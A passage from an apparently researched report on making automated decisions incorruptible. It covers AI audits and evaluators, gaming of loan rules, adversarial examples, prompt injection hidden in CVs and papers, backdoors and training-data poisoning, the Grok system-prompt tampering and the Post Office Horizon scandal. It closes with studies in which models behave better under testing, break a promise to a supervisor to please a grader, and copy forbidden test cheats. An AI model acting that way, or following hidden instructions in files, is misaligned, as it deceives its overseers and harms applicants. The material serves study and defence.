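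Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. That may be true, but few people outside the companies know enough to do this work, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This objection seems harder to answer, and it puts METR in a weaker position than a government bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss.

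### Standards, changes and consequences

Even a perfectly independent auditor would need a standard to check against. Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. METR has also been careful about the word, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

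The lack of standards also makes it harder to hold auditors liable. To find an auditor negligent, a court has to know what a careful auditor would have done. This is less of a problem in lending than in frontier AI, because a criterion such as giving the same score to applicants with the same inputs is easy to state and test.

An audit can also go out of date. Local Law 144 requires a new one every year, but a vendor could retrain its hiring tool the day after an audit. Checking the tool against a published hash of the approved version would show that it had changed, but not whether the change mattered. Audits of AI models can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, even though some of the most severe risks may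 arise while the company is using earlier versions internally.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better than usual as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes. The problem is similar to that of Volkswagen's emissions software, except that nobody has to program the difference in behaviour deliberately. A bank can respond by including real decisions in the audit sample as well as made-up applicants.

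Finally, a bad result may change nothing. Local Law 144 penalises missing audits and notices, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied and can keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason not to publish it. Under the Digital Services Act, however, the Commission can use an auditor's findings in an investigation and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Outside evaluators of AI developers can apply pressure only through publicity. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, which Anthropic had no obligation to delay.

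### The case for imperfect audits

Even so, outside review has revealed things the public would not otherwise have learned. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report, which METR could read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR had no power to stop anything, but its review made it harder for the company to choose the more comfortable wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already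 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Local Law 144 has had a smaller benefit of this kind. Its duty to publish audits made it possible to count the missing ones and allowed the Comptroller to criticise the law's enforcement. To comply, employers must also collect data on race and sex that they might otherwise never have looked at.

People may mistake a weak audit for a strong one. If a favourable report from a friendly auditor leads a regulator or judge to stop questioning a bank, applicants may be worse off than if the bank had no report. Lam and colleagues describe how trust can move from the company to its auditors, who then need auditing themselves.

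One easy protection is to publish an audit's limits with its result. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and METR tells its readers when important evidence is missing. A bank's auditor could do the same by listing the records it asked for and did not receive. If the credit agency had refused to show how it matches people to debts, the list would include that refusal, and the applicant with the stranger's car loan would know to check for a matching error.

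## Incorruptibility: resisting manipulation from outside

Nobody can bribe, trick or pressure an incorruptible official, or win one over to serve an interest group. Similarly, a decision system is incorruptible to the extent that people with a stake in a decision cannot change it by means such as feeding the system false inputs, tampering with its training data or winning over the staff who run it. Outsiders, such as loan applicants, can usually change only what they submit. Insiders can also alter the training data, the model or the decision threshold, so they call for different defences.

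Incorruptibility also differs from accuracy. The credit agency that added a stranger's car loan to an applicant's file made an error that could have affected anyone, whereas a manipulator looks for errors to exploit. Suppose an airport scanner misses 1 pistol in 100 in tests. If smugglers find a shape that hides a pistol from the scanner, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, nearly every pistol they pack with it may get through, even though the scanner would still detect 99% of the pistols in the original tests.

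### Gaming the loan rule

The applicant whom the loan rule refused with 4.5 points could reach 6 by claiming 2.5 years at the current address instead of 1. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game with two moves. The bank publishes a rule, and then each applicant decides whether to change their inputs, knowing the rule and the cost of each change. Applicants make a change if approval is worth more to them than the cheapest change that secures it. The bank wants to sort people by their original inputs, so it needs a rule that still works after everyone has reacted to it.

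Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents could respond by filling an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for moves like this, which aren't dishonest. Lying to a bank about an address is fraud, but the bank's calculation is much the same as the school's.

The bank could respond by raising the threshold from 6 points to 7.5. If every applicant can safely add 1.5 years, nobody with a true score below 6 could then get a loan by lying. But honest applicants who score at least 6 and less than 7.5 would lose loans they would have received under the old threshold. One of them is the applicant with the stranger's car loan, whose corrected score is 6.5. The rule also counts at most five years at an address, so a person who has lived in the same flat for ten years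 and scores 6.5 couldn't reach the new threshold even by lying about how long they have lived there.

A program can find a better rule than this if it is given the cost of each change. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that gets close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a simple form, as with books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. Their method beat a standard classifier on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even with only a little gaming.

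But greater accuracy for the bank raises costs for applicants. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving applicants would have to bear to be accepted. Under fairly natural assumptions about costs, they prove that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher burden. Suppose an extra point costs a settled applicant 200 euros and a newcomer 400. At a threshold of 6, a reliable borrower with 6 points pays nothing. At 7.5, a settled borrower with 6 points has to spend 300 euros and a newcomer 600. The higher threshold therefore increases the burden on both and creates a gap between them.

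These models assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on how people actually respond, with 1,557 participants in Kenya. A smartphone app guessed characteristics such as income from how people used their phones, and it paid some participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they earned a lot. When participants knew the details of the rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. Sending extra text messages, for example, is easier than getting other people to call. When the rules allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour, performance fell by only about 8%.

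The participants were not very good at gaming the rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that even those who saw the rule's weights varied widely in how they reacted, and those who didn't see them often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A bank that sets its threshold as if every applicant gamed the rule perfectly will therefore reject honest applicants to prevent cheating that mostly doesn't happen.

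### Gaming and real improvement

Not every reaction to a rule is a problem for the bank. An applicant who pays off a debt gets a higher score and is also more likely to repay the new loan. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the line by cause and effect. A change is improvement if it raises both the score and the true outcome, here repayment, and gaming if it raises only the score. For a whole population, they measure

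improvement = average outcome after people react to the rule − average outcome before

If 90% of applicants would have repaid before the bank published its rule and 92% would afterwards, the improvement is 2 percentage points.

This line differs from the one between honesty and lying. Suppose an applicant turns down a better-paid job in another city to keep the points they get for time at their address. Everything on the application is true, but the applicant is probably less able to repay than if they had moved.

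The bank may not know which of its inputs people can usefully change. It can see from old loans that people who stay put repay more often, but not whether staying put makes them repay. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as working out what causes what, which usually takes experiments or strong assumptions. Discarding every input that is merely a symptom isn't enough, because rewarding a symptom could still help. Paying phone bills on time may not itself make anyone a better borrower, but the easiest way to do it may be to get one's finances in order.

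The word "gaming" also reflects the bank's point of view. Miller and colleagues mention an argument by Burrell and others that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule. That seems right for a newcomer who finds a lawful way around the address term, because the term puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Checking what applicants claim

Banks don't have to accept whatever applicants write. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), the bank chooses how often to check each claim as well as how much weight to give it. In their simplest case, an applicant compares the cheapest honest way to get approval with

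price of lying = cost of the fake + chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 euros to an applicant. False proof of address costs 100 euros, and the cheapest honest way to qualify, paying off some debt early, costs 600. An applicant who is caught lying loses 2,000 euros, half from losing the loan and half from a penalty. If the bank catches 5% of fakes, lying costs 200 euros on average, less than the honest route. If it catches 40%, lying costs 900 and the applicant pays off the debt instead. The two routes cost the same when the bank catches 25%. With enough checking, a bank can keep using an input that is informative but easy to fake, without raising the threshold for everyone.

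In this model, catching 5% of fakes when each person caught loses a total of 10,000 euros deters people just as well as catching 25% when each loses 2,000. The difference matters to people the bank wrongly accuses. The stranger's car loan, for instance, could make an honest applicant seem to have concealed a debt. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks. They also find that the best amount of checking is the least that deters lying, because further checks mostly produce more false accusations. These theoretical results assume that applicants know their chances of getting caught.

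### Adversarial examples

A smuggler is harder to deter than a loan applicant and may be attacking a much more complicated model. The shape beside the pistol is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify it.

A simplified scanner shows why slight changes can be enough. It takes 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a pistol if the total is high enough. If random interference moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each 0.01 change so that all the effects add up, which shifts the total by 1, a hundred times as much. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the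 same way, so a scanner that copes well with random interference may still be easy to fool.

A defence that has stopped every known attack may fail against the next one, so some researchers look for mathematical guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove one for a method that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
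2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Call the probability of the most common answer pA and that of the runner-up pB. Then no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the result:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, and for 0.1 it gives −1.28. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "pistol" and 10% "no pistol", the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

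The guarantee holds because altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the answers can't change much. In the worst case, a move of 0.32 lowers "pistol" from 90% to 50% and raises "no pistol" from 10% to 50%. A larger move can flip the result. Cohen and colleagues prove that the same two probabilities can't guarantee a larger radius.

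A radius of 0.32 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.0032, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, already reaches this limit. A shape that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each is at a distance of 10, about 31 times the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attack that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, and it wouldn't cover turning the pistol on its side.

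It has other limits too:

- If the scanner wrongly answers "no pistol", the radius protects the wrong answer.
- The software estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee itself holds only with high probability, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes.
- More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled 49% of the images with a guarantee that changes smaller than 0.5 would not alter the label. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes, and others have published negative results about it. The method would be of little use for loans, because applicants who lie about their income can misstate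 it by large amounts.

### Hidden instructions to language models

Language models have a particular weakness because they receive a bank's or employer's instructions and the applicant's file as one stretch of text, with no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. Applicants can exploit this through prompt injection, which means adding text to the file to steer the model, usually where no human reader will see it. A model may follow a note in the file saying "approve this one", even though the same note would make a clerk suspicious.

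In July 2025, 18 arXiv preprints contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). Some were simple demands for a positive review, and others were detailed schemes for evaluating the paper. Srivastava's *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (September 2026) reported that the chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption had found a hidden prompt in an application for a legal compliance job. Hidden text has also appeared in an American court filing. Walsh's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) compares it to an old trick for raising websites in search results.

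*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common this is. They searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden text that seemed meant to influence screening in about 1%. More than 90% of these CVs contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills for the software to count. That leaves roughly 140 CVs with commands, or one in 1,400 of those searched. Some CVs already contained hidden text in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

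Whether text added to a CV can manipulate its ranking depends on the model and the other candidates. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented candidates for a job in IT support. When all ten were equally experienced and one CV contained an added sentence of praise or an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about four places on average. The older GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up by 2.4 places for an instruction but hardly at all for praise. When half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, an instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places with DeepSeek, past most of those with twice the experience.

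The benefit disappeared once about 80% of the candidates did the same. Baxi and colleagues attribute this to competition, but honest candidates could still lose out. If eight of ten equal candidates cheat and push the other two to the bottom, the cheats each gain only one place on average, while the two honest candidates each lose four. The experiment didn't measure what happened to candidates who left their CVs alone.

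The evidence on peer review is also mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real hidden prompts and found no clear effect, since the model praised the paper even without it. But controlled studies reviewed in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) found that hidden instructions raised ratings. Rewriting papers without changing their scientific content also raised ratings, by 0.45 points on average in one study. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) similarly swayed AI reviewers with visible edits, such as a rewritten abstract. Searching for hidden text won't catch these edits, and few people would call them cheating.

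### How often attacks succeed now

Developers and researchers mostly measure prompt injection on AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files while they work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model sometimes failed. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, averages results over many models, including some old and small ones.

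| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 0.5% of attempts |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant | 8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0 of 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
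| *INFUSE* | Average over models | 19.6% of attempts |

The same model can thus be very safe in one setting and unsafe in another, so a single figure is a poor measure of its safety. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But even a low rate of successful attacks adds up over many decisions. If a bank received 100,000 applications, 1% of them contained instructions to the model and 0.5% of those instructions worked, five applicants would dictate their own decisions.

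An employer can also search for injected text before the model processes the file, but general-purpose detectors work badly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues found that, among 10,000 CVs of which 100 were manipulated, one detector caught 87 of the manipulated ones, but only 0.9% of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged nearly every CV. Another caught 7. These detectors look for commands, so they can miss a hidden list of skills, which looks like any other list of skills.

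Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) write in *RAPIDS*, a paper from the job site Indeed, that frontier models can spot manipulated CVs but are too slow and expensive to run on every application. Zhang and colleagues get round this by first searching for text that a person couldn't see, then using a language model to check only the suspicious passages. Checking nearly 200,000 CVs this way costs about 20 dollars. About 14% of the alarms are false, often because of decorative text or remnants of a file conversion. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged candidate would have wrongly rejected roughly 280 people in this dataset.

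A bank can also give the model less to decide. If the model only copies the income and debts from the documents and ordinary software applies the loan rule, an instruction to approve the loan has no effect. Hidden text could still make the model copy the wrong income, but a clerk can check that figure against the payslip.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article mentions poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include adversarial examples and prompt injection.

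The article requires only measures that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which a provider can achieve. No provider of a system based on a language model could meet a duty of complete resistance, since every model in the competition failed at times. It is still unclear which measures count as appropriate, because the technical standard on cybersecurity isn't finished.

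The article fits some kinds of manipulation better than others. Somebody who hides instructions in a CV is clearly exploiting a weakness in the system, but an applicant who stays in a flat to collect points is not. An applicant who lies about an address is exploiting the bank's failure to check, which is more the deployer's responsibility than the provider's. A provider would probably find it hardest to defend ignoring hidden text, because Zhang and colleagues' method of looking for it costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV.

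## Incorruptibility: resisting those who build and run the system

A bank manager who wants to get a friend a loan can edit the friend's debt ratio, or lower the threshold from 6 points to 4 for an afternoon, without having to hide instructions in the application. Insiders can also alter the records afterwards and then assure everyone that they are reliable. The history of the British Post Office shows how much harm the people who run a system can do.

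### The Post Office and Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters regularly compared their cash with the amount Horizon had calculated. If the cash fell short, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from them. But errors in Horizon could produce a shortfall when no money was missing.

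Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after the first branches started using Horizon in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This was a good reason to check Horizon for faults, though it didn't prove there were any, because a better accounting system might also catch more thieves.

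For years the Post Office also denied that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. In December 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could add and alter transactions remotely. The denial mattered in criminal trials because if nobody else could change the accounts, the subpostmaster must have caused the shortfall.

The law made Horizon hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, as Horizon was spreading to the branches. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer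 Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system, and in Horizon's case the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled that access.

Even a fairly accurate system can make this presumption unsafe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches use the software, 10 subpostmasters a year steal, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 1 branch in 200 each year. There would be 10 real thefts and about 50 false alarms. The software would be right about 99.5% of branches, but five out of six subpostmasters with a reported shortfall would be innocent. A court needs to know what share of reported shortfalls are false, but the presumption lets it convict without that information.

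### The inquiry and the state of reform

An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Williams concluded that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, while the Post Office maintained that it was accurate. At least 59 people had considered suicide, and The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened.

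The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says this volume covers the human impact and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

Nobody seems to have put the errors in Horizon there on purpose, so the errors weren't corruption. But the Post Office demanded the missing money, investigated the subpostmasters, prosecuted many of them itself and vouched for the records, so its staff had strong reasons not to look for faults. The Post Office isn't the only organisation reported to have hidden a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug in the court service's software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

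The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), any reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI and algorithms, but not evidence that a device merely records. It would presumably cover a fraud score but not security camera footage.

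In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to bring back section 69. In March she tried a milder version, under which courts could admit seriously challenged computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after a debate on 10 March, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Another peer, Lord Arbuthnot, had the impression from a meeting that the minister wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which amended these rules in June, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

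Ministers have objected that nearly all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so a new burden of proof could hold up prosecutions. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence this common shouldn't be above the law, according to Parallel Parliament. In the March debate, Arbuthnot cited the minister's own letter, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Criminal courts in both countries still function under these requirements, which supports Kidron's position.

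Even if the presumption were reformed, a defendant would still need the records. Kidron asked in the same debate how someone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system. Parallel Parliament records Lord Beamish's complaint that the Post Office was then opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting system it had used before Horizon.

### Tampering with a learned model

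Experts could at least read Horizon's code, and a colleague who reads the loan rule will see an added line that gives one broker's customers 2 extra points. But an insider who tampers with a neural network changes only some of its numbers, and testers won't notice unless they happen to try an input that triggers the change. Researchers call this kind of hidden mechanism a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan model. The model does well in every test the bank runs. But the company can take any application, change it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and be sure that the model will approve it. The company then sells this service to applicants. The paper proves two results about such backdoors:

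- A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any model that nobody can find by submitting inputs. Without the secret key, it isn't feasible to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption on which much of internet security also depends.
- For some types of model, even an auditor with all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

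The second result covers one older training method and networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. It still limits what an auditor can promise about some models, even with full access to them.

Goldwasser and Kim's paper also considers remedies. A provider could prove that it ran the agreed training program honestly, but the proof must also cover the program's random numbers. This works if the bank only rents computing power, but much less well if it relies on the provider's expertise. The bank could train the model further, but some backdoors would survive. It could also add noise to the inputs, as in the method for airport scanners, but only if it knows roughly how large the dishonest changes are.

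Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor or limit its effects without detecting it. Whether this is possible depends on properties of the correct answers, and loan repayment is probably too irregular for a bank to rely on this defense.

People who don't control a model's training may still be able to corrupt the data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published the largest experiments so far on poisoning the data used in a language model's initial training (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though 100 were not. In the largest model,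 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a developer can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison.

The backdoor in these experiments only made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened the effect. But when Souly and colleagues trained finished models further, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. If a bank trains a language model on a million of its own loan files, an employee who prepares those files could probably slip in a few hundred poisoned ones.

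Backdoors planted by poisoning training data are easier to investigate than those written directly into a model's weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned examples can't hide the trigger condition cryptographically. A defender can reconstruct the condition if they have the whole model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. However, the defender has to obtain those examples, and the proof doesn't apply to someone who can edit the weights directly, as a dishonest provider could.

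### Changing the instructions

An insider can often change a language model's behaviour without touching the model, by editing the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the operator gives it. Someone did this on 14 May 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary.

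xAI called this an "unauthorized modification". It admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word for what happened. xAI had blamed an incident that February on an unauthorised change too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so it had already had a warning that its controls were weak.

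People noticed the May change within hours because it was so crude. If an employee told a bank's language model to be slightly more lenient with one broker's customers, it might take years for anyone to notice.

### Safeguards and the insiders they stop

Organisations have long used safeguards against their own staff, and most of them work for decision systems. Suppose an employee wants to lower the threshold of the loan rule from 6 points to 5. At a well-protected bank, the change would go through these steps:

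1. The employee writes the change but has no power to approve it, install it or edit the log. The bank gives those powers to other people, which is called separation of duties.
2. A second person, whom the bank picks at random from its qualified staff, reads the change and the reasons for it, and approves or rejects it.
3. A release officer uses a secret key to sign a hash of the complete approved version, including the model, the threshold and any instructions. The bank's computers refuse to run a version without a valid signature.
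4. The software logs who did what and when. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. The bank sends the newest hash to an outside auditor every day. Otherwise, an insider could rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash.
5. The bank publishes the new threshold and any instructions to a language model, with the date of the change.

Each safeguard stops some insiders and not others.

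| Safeguard | Whom it stops | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | A manager who would make a change and hide it | Colleagues who work together |
| Two-person approval | An employee acting alone | An employee whose reviewer is careless or dishonest |
| Signed releases | An administrator who swaps the files on the server | The key holder, or a developer who hid a backdoor before the signing |
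| Tamper-evident log | Anyone who wants to erase the evidence later | Anyone who doesn't mind discovery, or can act where nothing is logged |
| Published instructions | Staff who would add something indefensible | Anyone able to run a different version from the published one |

If 1 employee in 100 would abuse their position and the bank pairs people at random, about 1 pair in 10,000 will have two dishonest members. In practice, the protection is weaker, because code reviewers can rubber-stamp changes as easily as loan reviewers can rubber-stamp refusals. Published instructions are also more convincing if attested hardware confirms that the computer is running them.

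At the Post Office, a log whose hashes were held by an outside party could have shown a defendant's lawyer which transactions Fujitsu's staff had added. It would not have revealed the errors in the software, because a log that accurately records a wrong calculation shows no sign of a problem.

None of these safeguards restrains an owner who controls all of them. The owner of a bank can appoint both approvers, order the release officer to sign, and stop sending hashes to the auditor. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't help, because it concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties. Public ownership doesn't guarantee protection either, since the British government owned the Post Office throughout. Only people the owner can't dismiss, such as judges and regulators, can restrain an owner, and they need enough access to find out what happened.

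### Can a system's own aims corrupt it?

All these safeguards guard against people who misuse a system. But a model may also learn aims in training that its developers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The model may then learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is normally invisible, because such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

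Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

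| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. In another test, on coding style, an open model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so their figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests, all of which involved coding.

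Models can also start cheating without further training, just from seeing what other models do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and they could pass it only with a cheat that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it.

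When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

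Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

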